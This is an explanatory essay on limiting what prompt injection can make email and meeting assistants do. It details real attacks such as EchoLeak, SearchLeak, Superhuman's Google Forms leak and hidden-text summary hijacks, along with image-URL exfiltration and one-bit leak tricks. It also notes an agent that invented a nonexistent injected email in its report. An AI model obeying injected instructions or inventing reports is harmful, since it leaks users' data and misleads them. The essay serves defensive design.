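# Limiting what untrusted text can make an email and meeting assistant do

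## How a stranger's text can direct an assistant

An email and meeting assistant is software built around a language model, a program that writes text by predicting how the text so far continues. The assistant reads its user's messages, calendar and meeting transcripts, and acts on them by sending replies, booking meetings and creating tasks. Other people wrote or spoke much of what it reads. If one of them includes an instruction meant for the assistant, the model may follow it as if the user had given it. Security researchers have called this *prompt injection* since 2022. No known training method or filter fully prevents it, so many engineers now assume that it will sometimes succeed and try to limit the damage.

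### How assistants came to read mail and meetings

In *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, the software developer Willison (2023) reported the first attack on a ChatGPT plugin that he had seen in the wild. Someone had added an instruction to the end of a video's transcript, where a plugin that summarised videos would read it.

Summaries are still the main thing AI notetakers sell. The news agency AP (2026) describes tools that record and transcribe a call and, seconds after an hour-long meeting, deliver a recap and a to-do list for everyone who took part. TechTarget's *Securing AI meeting assistants* describes newer products that also send out the transcript and summary automatically, coordinate schedules and follow up on action items. Transcripts also go to other companies' software. Chris Pedregal, who runs the notetaker company Granola, said in Platformer's *This AI notetaker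 won't sell surveillance to your boss* that his fastest-growing chart is for connectors, which let outside agents search a user's old meetings. Granola connects to both Claude and ChatGPT.

By February 2026, Fowler had heard of a number of people, some of them "very senior and powerful", who had given a model access to their whole mail account (*Agentic Email*, 2026). The model decided which messages to ignore, drafted some replies for approval, sent others by itself, and could accept or decline meetings.

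Those people had mostly set things up themselves, but in the autumn the large vendors began to offer the same thing ready-made. CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026) covers an agent that works across Gmail, Google's document programs and outside services such as Slack. In Google's own example, reported in Wprost's *Gemini pracuje jak kolega z zespołu. Google pokazuje agenta AI dla firm*, the agent arranges a meeting by working out from earlier conversations whom to invite, checking the calendars and writing to the guests from outside the company. Microsoft's competing agent, Autopilot, runs continuously in the cloud. Spataro (2026) presented it on 17 November 2026 in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026), Autopilot starts by going through the last 30 days of mail, meetings,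 chats and files that its user can open, without sending or changing anything. Afterwards it can follow up on email threads without waiting for a prompt. In one of Microsoft's examples, the evaluation of a supplier, Autopilot draws up the schedule, prepares the meetings and checks progress with the people involved. At their launches both products were in restricted testing, Google's with selected companies and Microsoft's with some customers in the United States.

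### An agent and its tools

By itself, a language model only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when developers connect it to tools that let its output cause actions. They give the model a list of these tools, each with a name and the details it needs. A tool for sending mail, for example, needs a recipient, a subject and a body. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed form, known as a *tool call*, ordinary software outside the model performs the action. The details in the request are called its arguments. The software then adds the result to the text the model already has, and the model runs again on the longer text. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of this loop, in which the model produces either a tool call or a message to the user on each turn. The loop ends with a final message or when the agent reaches a cap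 on the number of turns.

Suppose Alice buys components for a manufacturing company. Her inbox holds quotations from two competing suppliers, a colleague's note on the highest price the company will pay, and private mail. This morning she had a video call with one of the suppliers, and her notetaker transcribed it. She now asks her assistant, in a single request, to summarise the call, create tasks for whatever the two sides agreed, send the supplier a follow-up, and book the next meeting.

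The assistant's first tool call fetches the transcript. The second searches the inbox for earlier correspondence with the supplier, so that the follow-up fits with what Alice wrote last week. The assistant then makes the calls that change something: one for each task, one to send the email, and one to put the meeting in the calendar and invite the supplier. Finally, it shows Alice the summary. The model writes each call after reading the results of earlier ones, which makes the assistant useful because Alice doesn't have to spell out the tasks or the date.

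It also gives the supplier a way to influence the assistant. Halfway through the transcript, somebody on the supplier's side addresses the assistant instead of Alice and asks it to include the competing quotation from her inbox in the follow-up mail. Alice may have missed this or taken it for a joke. The model processes this request the same way it processed hers.

### One stream of text

On each turn, the model receives one long text. *OSynth* (2026), an evaluation of systems that process meetings, reproduces the prompt template that some of them use. In the fullest version, a single prompt for a meeting summary contains the instructions, the transcript, the system's summaries and action items from earlier meetings, a list of colleagues with their roles, the meeting's agenda title and a digest of recent workspace email. Including all of this is a sensible way to get a good summary, but it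 also puts a sentence from somebody's email a few lines away from the developer's instructions.

Developers usually label the parts of the text as standing instructions, the user's request or results from tools, and training teaches models to give the standing instructions and the user more weight. But the labels are themselves text in the same stream, and although the model has learned to treat labelled parts differently, nothing forces it to. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside the model there are no data and no instructions, only a "next token", the next piece of text to predict.

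The title of his article refers to a comparison that most programmers make, with a kind of attack on website databases. Websites keep their records in databases, many of which take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds its command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can then get the database to run it, and attackers have read and altered entire databases this way. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the command with a gap for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure before the surname is inserted, so nothing in the surname can become part of the command.

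A database can separate commands from values because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser determine which of the two each character belongs to. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that natural language has no grammar that separates them this way. "Please send the figures by Friday" may be an order, a report of somebody else's order or a textbook example, all in the same words. Putting special characters around the untrusted text doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues note that defenders borrowed that technique from SQL, and that a language model has no fixed rules that would make the border binding.

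David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection does harm, because people who know SQL injection expect an equally clean fix, and he doubts there will ever be one. He also worries that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites whose builders had not dealt with the risk. Better defaults spread only after a decade of break-ins. Companies are now building language models into most of their applications, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they do so without prompt injection in mind.

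### What outsiders can write into

*Untrusted text* is any text the assistant reads that someone other than its user could have written, spoken or altered. The definition depends on who could have done so because the assistant usually cannot find out who did.

In a mailbox, a stranger's text can appear in the body of a message, the subject line, the attachments and the quoted thread at the bottom. Quoted threads are easy to overlook, but a reply from a colleague Alice trusts may include an outsider's paragraphs, and anyone who replies can edit the text they quote. The formatting code in an email can also hide words from Alice while leaving them readable to a program.

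A calendar invitation can also carry a stranger's instructions, because the sender writes its title and description. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a case that the security company Miggo found in Google's Gemini and that Google has since mitigated. Miggo's researchers put an instruction in the description of an invitation. When the user later asked an ordinary question about the day's schedule, Gemini read the description and followed the instruction. According to CX Today's *A Google Calendar Invite, a Hidden Prompt*, the instruction was to summarise the user's meetings for a given day and write the summary into a new calendar event. This gave the researchers access to private meeting data without the user doing anything except asking about the schedule.

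Outsiders in a meeting can speak and type in the chat. CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* describes research in which ordinary audio, embedded with instructions that listeners barely notice, caused models that process sound to take unauthorised actions. For most attacks, though, plain speech is enough, because the notetaker transcribes everything that is said.

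The transcript that results is deceptive. Alice's own tool produced it, it sits in Alice's own folder, and a program that sorted documents by their creator would file it next to her private notes. Yet the supplier's people chose perhaps half the words in it. Zhang and colleagues accordingly count meeting transcripts and forwarded emails as untrusted even when the user hands them to the assistant personally, since nobody can generally verify where the contents came from. (Working out the origin of each part of a transcript is possible to some extent, and difficult.)

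A summary can be worse than the transcript because it may omit who said what. "The supplier's sales manager asked for the volume forecast" becomes "Action item: send volume forecast", and an agent that reads only the summary cannot tell who made the request. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) expect people to exploit summaries without hidden commands. A participant who wants a point on the record can repeat it, raise it early, and use phrases such as "key takeaway" that match the headings in the notetaker's output. The participant's preferences can then enter a document that looks like the company's own and that colleagues later treat as impartial evidence. The essay is mostly a forecast, supported by research on how models summarise rather than by observed meetings.

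### Requests that belong in the message

A rule that the assistant should ignore every request in untrusted text would stop it from doing useful work. In Alice's errand, the supplier asked on the call for a volume forecast by Friday, which should become a task, and proposed Tuesday at ten, which should become the meeting. If the assistant ignored both, Alice would have to add the task and schedule the meeting herself.

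*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) builds its case on examples. In one, someone emails to ask for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email is a problem only if that approval isn't real, and an assistant that ignores all such claims will also ignore the true ones. In another example, the contracts department sends a draft supplier agreement. One version of the email claims that company policy has pre-authorised the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. In both versions, whether the assistant should reply depends on what the user asked for. It should reply if the user wanted receipts confirmed, but not if the user only wanted a summary of pending legal mail.

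They use this to make what they call an informal impossibility argument. If a rule permits an action under some circumstances, an attacker can falsely claim that those circumstances hold. A defender who tightens the rule enough to stop every false claim will also block honest requests. The assistant can't tell honest requests from dishonest ones if it doesn't have the evidence when it has to decide.

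The argument is persuasive about the model's judgement, but some mistakes still do more harm than others. If a false claim adds an unnecessary entry to Alice's task list, she can delete it, but nobody can recall an email that contains the competitor's quotation once it has been sent. A designer who can't make the assistant judge correctly can still decide which of its mistakes will have consequences.

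### The attacker and the two harms

Disagreements about whether a defence works are often about what the attacker can do, as Narisetty and colleagues observe, so it is best to specify that in advance. In their threat model, which this section follows, the attacker can put text in front of Alice's assistant by emailing her, inviting her to a meeting, or speaking or typing in one. The attacker knows how the assistant works, including any defences, and can adjust the wording and try again. The attacker can't change the model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its output) or the code that carries out tool calls. Alice's own request counts as trusted, though this assumption can fail, for instance when she pastes in a paragraph that somebody sent her.

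Zhang and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who may query the agent any number of times but doesn't know its tools or the defence in use. For a commercial product, assuming a stronger attacker seems safer, because the supplier can buy the assistant that Alice uses, set it up on its own mailbox and test wordings until one works. Keeping the notetaker secret wouldn't help much either. Pedregal concedes to Platformer that other people on a call don't know by default that Granola is running, but an attacker who wrongly guesses that it is has wasted only one sentence.

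An attack of this kind can leak private data or make the assistant take actions its user didn't want. Security engineers call these breaches of confidentiality and integrity, respectively.

A leak needs an *outgoing channel*, meaning any action or display through which data can reach an outsider. Sent mail is one, and so is a calendar entry if the outsider is on the guest list or can see the calendar. A web address can also carry data out. When the assistant opens a page or its window loads a picture, whoever runs the site receives the requested address, which can contain Alice's data. Fowler uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes leaks possible, which is untrusted content, sensitive information and a means of communicating externally. An assistant with full access to a mail account has all three. Fowler's most alarming example is the password reset. Many services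 let people back into their accounts by sending them an email, so anyone who can get the assistant to forward that email can take over the account.

The passage in the transcript could cause unwanted actions even if Alice's inbox contained nothing confidential. It could make the assistant accept a price in her name, cancel the meeting with the rival supplier or create a task for a colleague to pay an invoice. Closing every outgoing channel would prevent only the first of these and perhaps the second. The supplier has no right to do any of this in Alice's systems, but the assistant does, so the supplier uses the assistant to do it. The traditional name for such a program is a *confused deputy*, a program that someone tricks into using its privileges for them because they have none of their own. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently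 confusable" and concludes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

In Alice's case, a single tool call causes both harms. She wants the assistant to send the follow-up email to the supplier, who is also the attacker, so her task requires emailing the attacker. A rule that checked only whether the recipient was correct would let the assistant send the supplier the competing quotation.

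### Making the model refuse, or limiting what follows

One remedy is to train the model to disregard instructions in untrusted text, mark that text more clearly, or put a filter in front of the model to look for attacks. These defences reduce the number of successful attacks, but attackers who adapt to them have got past most of the defences that researchers have tested. All of these defences rely on the model, or another model, to recognise an attack.

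The other remedy restricts what the model's output can do, without making the model harder to fool. Ordinary code outside the model decides which tool calls go through, and its rules stay the same whatever text a transcript contains. David C recommends emphasizing safeguards of this kind, which contain no language model and constrain what the system can do. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar argument when he presented Autopilot. TecnoAndroid's *Copilot integra Word, Excel e PowerPoint e lancia Autopilot* reports that he admitted a technology this powerful and this poorly understood can't, by definition, be trusted, and proposed separating the intelligence a model supplies from the authority people grant it. For Autopilot, this means that administrators can limit an agent's permissions or block it, the system logs what the agent does, and some actions can require a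 person's approval. It isn't yet clear how well these controls work in practice.

One simple answer to how tight the restriction should be is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. David C reports that this rule came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The supplier can't create tasks in Alice's list, send mail in her name or put meetings in her calendar on her behalf. An assistant that followed the rule strictly could therefore give Alice her summary after reading the transcript, but it couldn't do the other three jobs.

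## Output restricted to text: what it prevents and what it leaves

Suppose Alice drops the other three jobs and asks only for the summary. Her assistant can then be much simpler. Ordinary code fetches the transcript and passes it to the model, which has no tools, and whatever the model writes appears on her screen. If the supplier's remark leads the model to write an email containing the competing quotation, Alice sees the email as an odd paragraph in her summary, but nobody receives it.

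In a design with *text-only output*, the model that reads untrusted text can return text but can't make tool calls. The code around the model must use Alice's request to choose what the model reads, and it must treat the entire output as characters to display. A program that searches the output for requests in the tool-call format and carries them out is an agent, even if its developer has told the model never to write any.

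Let *r* be Alice's request, *x* the untrusted text, *y* the model's output and *A* the actions that the software performs. In an ordinary agent, *y* and *A* both depend on *r* and *x*. With text-only output, *y* = *g*(*r*, *x*) but *A* = *f*(*r*). The supplier chooses part of *x* and can therefore push *y* towards anything the model can write, but *A* is the same for every *x*. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's training, so it holds even for a model that follows every instruction in its input.

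Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, calls a defence deterministic if it rules out a particular attack and probabilistic if it only makes the attack less likely, as a filter does. Restricting output to text is a deterministic defence. It is also the simplest way to follow a rule that Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, quotes from a paper on design patterns for agents. The rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action.

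Read-only tools don't fit the design either. Opening a web page changes nothing in Alice's accounts, but if the model supplies the address, it can send out her data by including it there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email got the feature to find sensitive messages and visit an address that contained their data. The request came from the service's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers could have missed it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

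The assistant can still write the follow-up and list the tasks, but Alice has to copy them where they belong. Outlook's "Draft with Copilot" works roughly like this. According to Microsoft, the model generates the text, and the user must approve it and send the email. A user who only wants a summary loses nothing under this design.

### Text that fetches pictures

Models often write in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks for headings, bold type, links and pictures. The chat window displays this as a formatted page. If the page includes a picture, the browser automatically requests it from the address in the text. If that address belongs to the supplier and ends with the highest price Alice's company will pay, the request sends the supplier that price.

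Here the model wrote a line of text without making a tool call, and the browser sent a request because of that text. In the formula, the request is an action that depends on *x*, and the designer forgot to include it in *A*. A link in the output can carry data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

Both routes are older than the current assistants. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a vulnerability a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. An email caused Copilot to search the user's inbox and put what it found into a clickable link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Amazon fixed a similar problem with links in its assistant Q for Business by not rendering them.

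### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and Teams chats that the employee can open, and giving the model the relevant passages. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that Copilot couldn't send email on its own. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, still found a way to extract data from it by sending one email, without the employee having to click anything. Aim Labs reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025.

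Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how his team carried out the attack. The team wrote a long email with headings such as employee onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under each, so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions on many subjects. The instructions were to take the most sensitive information available and put it into a web address. The team addressed them to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections missed the email.

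Copilot's next safeguard was a filter that removed links to outside sites from its answers. Markdown has several ways of writing a link, and the filter recognised only the usual one, in which the address comes directly after the words that the reader sees. Links in the reference form, which puts the address on a separate line further down, got through. Pictures in the reference form did too, and with a picture the attacker no longer needed the user to click.

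The attacker also had to get past the browser. A web page can come with a *content security policy*, a list of domains from which the browser may load pictures and other material, and the attacker's domain wasn't on Copilot's list. But the list had more than two dozen entries, and some of the services on those domains would fetch any address in a request. A SharePoint service did so only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams service had no such condition. The browser requested a picture from Teams, and Teams forwarded the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server. The email also included an instruction never to refer to it "for compliance reasons", so Copilot didn't mention where the strange answer had come from.

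Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published its advisory on 11 June. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of ten. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records the US National Vulnerability Database's rating as 7.5. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia believes no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack.

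A filter that recognised every form of link would have stopped the attack whatever the model wrote. A better classifier could not guarantee that, because the email read like a request from one employee to another. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft has since begun stripping reference-style links and embedded pictures from incoming external content. They also recommend tagging external text and instructing the model to treat it as non-authoritative, but that again relies on the model to comply.

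A year later, researchers again got data out of Copilot through its display. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began with a link to Copilot's own search page. The link contained a search query that Copilot treated as instructions, and the user only had to click. Microsoft had Copilot convert any formatting code in an answer into harmless text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the picture before the conversion began. Microsoft's search engine Bing was a permitted domain, and it has a feature that fetches a picture from any address it receives. The demonstration sent out an email's subject line, which is enough to steal a login code if the subject line contains one. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has patched it.

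### Superhuman

The leak in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, needed fewer steps. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes an attack that began when a user asked for a summary of the last hour's mail. One of the messages contained an instruction, and the attack worked even though the user hadn't opened that message. The instruction was hidden in white text on a white background, but PromptArmor says the attack would have worked without hiding it.

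Superhuman also had a list of permitted domains, which included the one where Google hosts its documents. Google Forms, a questionnaire tool, uses the same domain and lets anyone write a URL that submits a completed form as soon as a browser requests it. The instruction made the assistant put the contents of the user's emails into such a URL and present it as an image. When Superhuman tried to display the image, it submitted the emails' contents to the attacker's form. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several sensitive emails this way in a single response, and parts of more than 40 emails in another test.

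PromptArmor reported the problem on the evening of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed a first repair on Tuesday. It deployed more repairs on 18 December and, after further reports from PromptArmor, on 11 January 2026. The two companies disclosed the problem the next day. PromptArmor also found that an email could make Superhuman's assistant, which could open web pages, visit an attacker's address with inbox data attached, and no change to the display would have prevented that.

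Other companies' products had the same weakness. PromptArmor also extracted emails from OpenAI's Codex, through a picture and a Google form, while Codex was sorting a user's inbox. In Notion, a program for shared documents, the assistant proposed an edit that contained such a picture. PromptArmor found that the data left whether or not the user accepted the edit, because the browser had to load the picture to show the proposal. Asking for approval does not prevent this kind of leak, which happens before the user answers.

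### Displaying text safely

The most thorough remedy is to display the output as plain text. The program then shows the notation's punctuation marks as ordinary characters, and nothing in the output can trigger a request. Alice loses headings, bold type and clickable links, which she would hardly miss in a half-page summary but might miss a lot in a long one. Some programs automatically turn anything that looks like a web address into a link, so the developer has to switch that off too.

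Designers who want to keep formatting can remove only the pictures, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak show two ways this can fail. A filter that searches the text for pictures must recognize every way of writing one, and it must finish before the browser receives anything. It is safer for the program to work out the answer's structure first, using the same code that will later display it, and then keep only headings, lists, bold type and other elements on a short list of harmless ones. This blocks pictures even when they are written in a way the developer has never heard of. Varonis likewise advises developers to clean output when it is displayed, not afterwards.

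Links are harder to give up, because a summary is more useful when it links to the original messages. If the program shows the full address before the browser opens it, Alice may notice that it leads to an unknown site. This works best for short addresses, because she is unlikely to study a long one, and encoded data looks much like the meaningless strings in ordinary web addresses. For links to her own mail, it is better to have the model write only a message number, which the program turns into a link. Because the model never writes the address, it can't put data in it.

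A list of permitted domains gives some protection, but in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the attack on Superhuman's display, the data went out through a domain on the list. The developers had apparently included domains whose owners they trusted. They needed to check whether an outsider could receive data through each domain, which is possible wherever strangers can create forms or a service fetches web addresses on request. Very few large domains pass this check. A strict list might contain only a server that hosts the program's own icons and does nothing else.

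Checking addresses for private data is the weakest remedy. The attacker can provide two picture addresses, neither containing any of Alice's data, and ask the model to use one if her company's price limit is above a certain figure and the other if it isn't. The attacker learns the answer from which picture the browser requests. A choice among *n* addresses reveals up to log₂ *n* bits, so a single picture chosen from 1,024 addresses can reveal ten bits, enough to specify the price limit quite closely. Microsoft mentions a similar one-bit leak through tools, where an attacker can observe whether the assistant made a call.

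The notetaker Granola uses several of these remedies. PromptArmor's *Granola AI Security Risks and Remediations* (2026) reports that the desktop program replaced images with a link and a small image icon, whether they were written in the usual form or the reference form. When a user clicked a link to an external site, the program showed a warning with the full address. It also removed HTML or displayed it as inactive text.

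Granola's mobile app lacked the desktop version's protection against pictures. PromptArmor considered the risk low at the time because the vulnerable part of the app mostly handled trusted data, but expected it to grow once users could add documents from elsewhere. Granola said it would bring the app into line with the desktop version in the week of 23 March 2026. Because the same model wrote for both, a test of the desktop version alone would have suggested that mobile users were safe too. Each program that displays the model's text needs its own protection. If a notetaker emails its summaries to everyone who took part, whether pictures load depends on each recipient's mail program.

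How much a faulty display can leak depends on what else the model has read. Grammarly's document assistant had nearly the same flaw as Superhuman's, but PromptArmor judged it less serious because the assistant seemed to process only the open document and the user's questions. eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* recommends limiting Copilot's access to Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint where it isn't required. Alice's assistant doesn't need to see her inbox to summarise the call. If it reads only the transcript, the most it can leak to the supplier is a conversation the supplier took part in.

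### Misleading summaries

Assume now that Alice's program displays plain text and fetches nothing. The supplier still has some control over what she reads.

*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a small experiment by Gibney at the security company Forcepoint. He built a summariser for Outlook around the model Claude Haiku 4.5, with a plain instruction to summarise the email and no protection against injection. He then sent it two versions of an invoice email that looked almost identical on screen. One contained hidden text telling the summariser to use a different amount and date and not to mention the hidden text. The reader saw 537 characters of that version, while the summariser also received the 472 hidden ones.

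Gibney decided what would count as success before he started, and ran each version ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave a false date and time and the false amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. None mentioned the real deadline of 21 August, which appeared in all ten summaries of the clean email, and none hinted at the hidden notice or a contradiction. Gibney had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so the ten runs are close to one result repeated ten times. He tested one email and one model, in what he calls the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The experiment shows that a summary can get every important detail wrong and still look normal, but not how often this would happen with a commercial product.

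Marco Figueroa found a similar weakness in a real assistant, Google's Gemini, and reported it to 0din, which TechSpot describes as Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. Hidden text in an email could make Gemini's summary include a fake security alert, which Fox News says appeared to come from Google.

Criminals have also started to write phishing emails for both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Infosecurity Magazine reports on research, published by the security company Barracuda on 7 October 2026, into phishing emails (messages meant to trick people into giving up passwords or money) that carried hidden instructions for an AI assistant. One sample looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge a message by its sender's reputation. Its attachment was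 locked with a password that the email supplied. If the recipient ignored the message, the hidden text could get the assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent. In another example, an invoice contained an instruction for the assistant to list changing a supplier's payment details as a priority action in its summary. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

Meeting participants don't need to hide instructions in their remarks to influence a summary. Evron and Schneier expect some to phrase what they say for the notetaker, using statements that anyone is allowed to make. Their examples include calling a supply problem "the main factor" in a delay, and telling colleagues that the gain in efficiency matters and the temporary cost does not. They cite research showing that models often give too much weight to the beginning and end of a transcript and too little to the middle.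 A supplier who opens the call with the favourable part of the offer and mentions the surcharge after forty minutes may therefore get a better summary than the offer deserves. The transcript would contain no attack for a filter to find.

Summaries can also be false when there has been no attack. A writer at madewithlove had an agent that read each incoming email and sent him a short report. It once reported a suspicious message containing a prompt injection, but he couldn't find any such message. The log showed that the agent had received only the first 2 kilobytes of a 52-kilobyte response, with the email's content cut off. The model had then made up a message that included an attack and the name of one of his real projects. He blames this at least partly on his own warnings about prompt injection, but admits he can't prove it.

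### Why a restriction on actions can't keep a summary honest

Restricting the assistant to text output prevents untrusted text from influencing its actions. The untrusted text can still influence the summary, and no design can prevent this, because a useful summary has to depend on what the supplier said. A program that tried to block only improper influence would have to determine what a fair summary of the call looks like, and Alice could then use that program instead of the assistant.

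Microsoft points out that any text given to a model is meant to influence its output, so it counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it affects security, for example by leaking data or causing an unintended action. This is sensible for a company that has to decide which reports to treat as flaws in its software. Alice may see it differently if a false summary leads her to pay €46,200 to the wrong account. She would then have carried out the attacker's action herself, using her own valid permissions.

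A false summary is harder for Alice to detect than a lie in the email itself, which she can compare with what she knows about the sender. In Gibney's experiment, the visible email was accurate and the lie appeared only in the summary. Because the summary came from her own software, she had less reason to doubt it, and she could notice the lie only by reading the email, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Invoice fraud existed long before language models, however, and a company that already checks new payment details by calling a known number is protected against both kinds of lie.

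### Making summaries easier to check

Since the summary can't be made immune to untrusted text, the practical aim is to limit the damage and make it easy for Alice to discover. Gibney advises passing the model only the text that the user would see, which is a fairly strong remedy for hidden text. It would have defeated his own attack and probably Figueroa's. It works better than searching for each hiding trick separately. Infosecurity Magazine lists four that Barracuda often encountered, including HTML comments and zero-width characters. The remedy does nothing about words that the supplier speaks aloud.

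Quotations linked to the source let Alice check individual statements. For each point in the summary, the model must supply a passage copied word for word from the transcript or email. Ordinary code then looks for the passage in the original and rejects the point if it isn't there. If it is, the code adds the speaker's name and a link. The invented message at madewithlove would have failed this check, as long as the code searched the email itself and not the text the model had written. The false invoice amount appeared in the hidden text, so its quotation would have passed if the code searched everything the summariser received, and failed only if the code searched just the visible part.

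An accurate quotation can still mislead. A summary might quote "We can deliver by Friday" and leave out the next sentence, "but only if you order double the quantity". Alice also can't find omissions by checking quotations. If the summary leaves out the surcharge, there is no passage for her to click on. For a mailbox, code can help by printing the number of messages next to the summary and listing the ones it leaves out. To find what is missing from the summary of an hour-long conversation, Alice would have to look through the transcript.

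Another remedy is to write a separate summary for each sender. The program runs the model on each correspondent's messages alone, then puts the results together under headings written by code. An instruction in the supplier's email can then distort only the paragraph about the supplier, so it can't hide a complaint from another customer or invent a request from Alice's manager. It also can't leak the competing quotation, because that was never in the same run. Code should take the headings from the authenticated address, not the name in the message, and order the paragraphs by date or by a list that Alice maintains. If the model chose the order, senders could try to move up by making their messages sound urgent.

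The drawback is that the model can no longer connect what different people wrote. Alice might well want to know which of the two suppliers is cheaper, but the model can't compare their messages if the program keeps them apart. She could compare the two paragraphs herself, or code could compare two prices extracted as numbers. Replies that quote earlier messages mix several people's words in one email, so the program has to cut the quoted part or treat the whole email as the work of the least trusted person in it. In a meeting, the speakers answer one another, so separate summaries for each speaker read poorly.

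Evron and Schneier mention several remedies for meetings, such as tagging text by its source, giving repeated statements less weight, and weighting remarks by the speaker's role, but they report no tests of them. Tagging is the most promising because Alice can apply her own judgement when she reads "the supplier's sales manager called the price final" instead of "the price is final". Weighting by role seems doubtful because it would give less of the summary to a manipulative outsider, but also to the junior engineer who noticed that the part doesn't fit.

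### When another program reads the summary

Everything so far assumes that a person reads the output. But Alice's company has bought a second product, an agent that reads the notes in her folder at five o'clock each day and carries out the action items. It does this with tools that search her inbox and send mail.

On the call, the supplier's sales manager says that Alice will send over the other offer so that everyone can compare. Alice says nothing. The notetaker's model can only output text, and it writes a harmless-looking line in its summary: "Alice to send competing quotation to supplier by end of day." Alice glances at the summary and closes it. At five o'clock the second agent opens the summary. Because Alice's own software created it and it lists a task under her name, the agent finds the quotation in her inbox and sends it to the supplier.

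The notetaker's guarantee held throughout, because its model made no tool calls and its display fetched nothing. But the supplier still got exactly what the passage in the transcript was meant to obtain through the full assistant, a few hours later. In the formula, *y* became part of another program's request, and that program's actions depend on its request. A system made of several programs has the guarantee only if everything that reads the summary, and everything that reads what those readers write, is either a person or a program that cannot act.

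A filter in front of the second agent wouldn't help much. The summary doesn't record who made the request, so a filter checking for text that seems to come from an outsider would find only an ordinary item in Alice's notes.

Developers have already built automatic processes that pass strangers' text to an agent with tools. PromptArmor built one for a sales department with OpenAI's Agent Builder, a product for assembling such processes without programming. The process read enquiries that strangers had typed into an online form, looked up the company's customer records and sent personalised emails. An enquiry containing an instruction made it email customer data to the attacker. In *PromptSpy*, Kumar describes a longer chain, in which different agents write an email, summarise it, extract tasks and draft a reply. He recommends checking the text at each handover and recording where it came from.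 *PromptSpy* is a simulation meant to illustrate the problem, and it doesn't measure how often an instruction gets through the whole chain.

Granola's integrations can send its notes to programs such as Slack, Notion and the customer database HubSpot. PromptArmor sees little danger to Granola itself in this, because the notes only go outwards and Granola's agent can't operate the other programs. The danger is instead to the programs that receive the notes. PromptArmor advises that they shouldn't render the text as Markdown or HTML or automatically start irreversible actions based on it, and that they should clearly mark it as potentially untrustworthy output from a language model. Such a mark helps a person who sees it, but to an agent it is just more text unless code outside the model checks for the mark and withholds the agent's tools.

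The second reader may also be the same assistant later, if it stores part of the summary in its memory and consults it for an unrelated request. Alice's company can avoid all this by keeping agents with tools away from anything a model wrote after reading outsiders' text. If the company still wants the action items carried out automatically, it can use an ordinary script that recognises only a few kinds of task, none of which involves sending mail.

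## Fixed scripts that carry out the model's output

An *executor script* is ordinary code placed between the model and the tools. The model reads the untrusted text and writes a request in a fixed format. The script checks the request against fixed rules, then performs one of a few listed actions or does nothing. Unlike text-only output, this design lets the supplier's words change something in Alice's systems, but only in ways a programmer has chosen beforehand.

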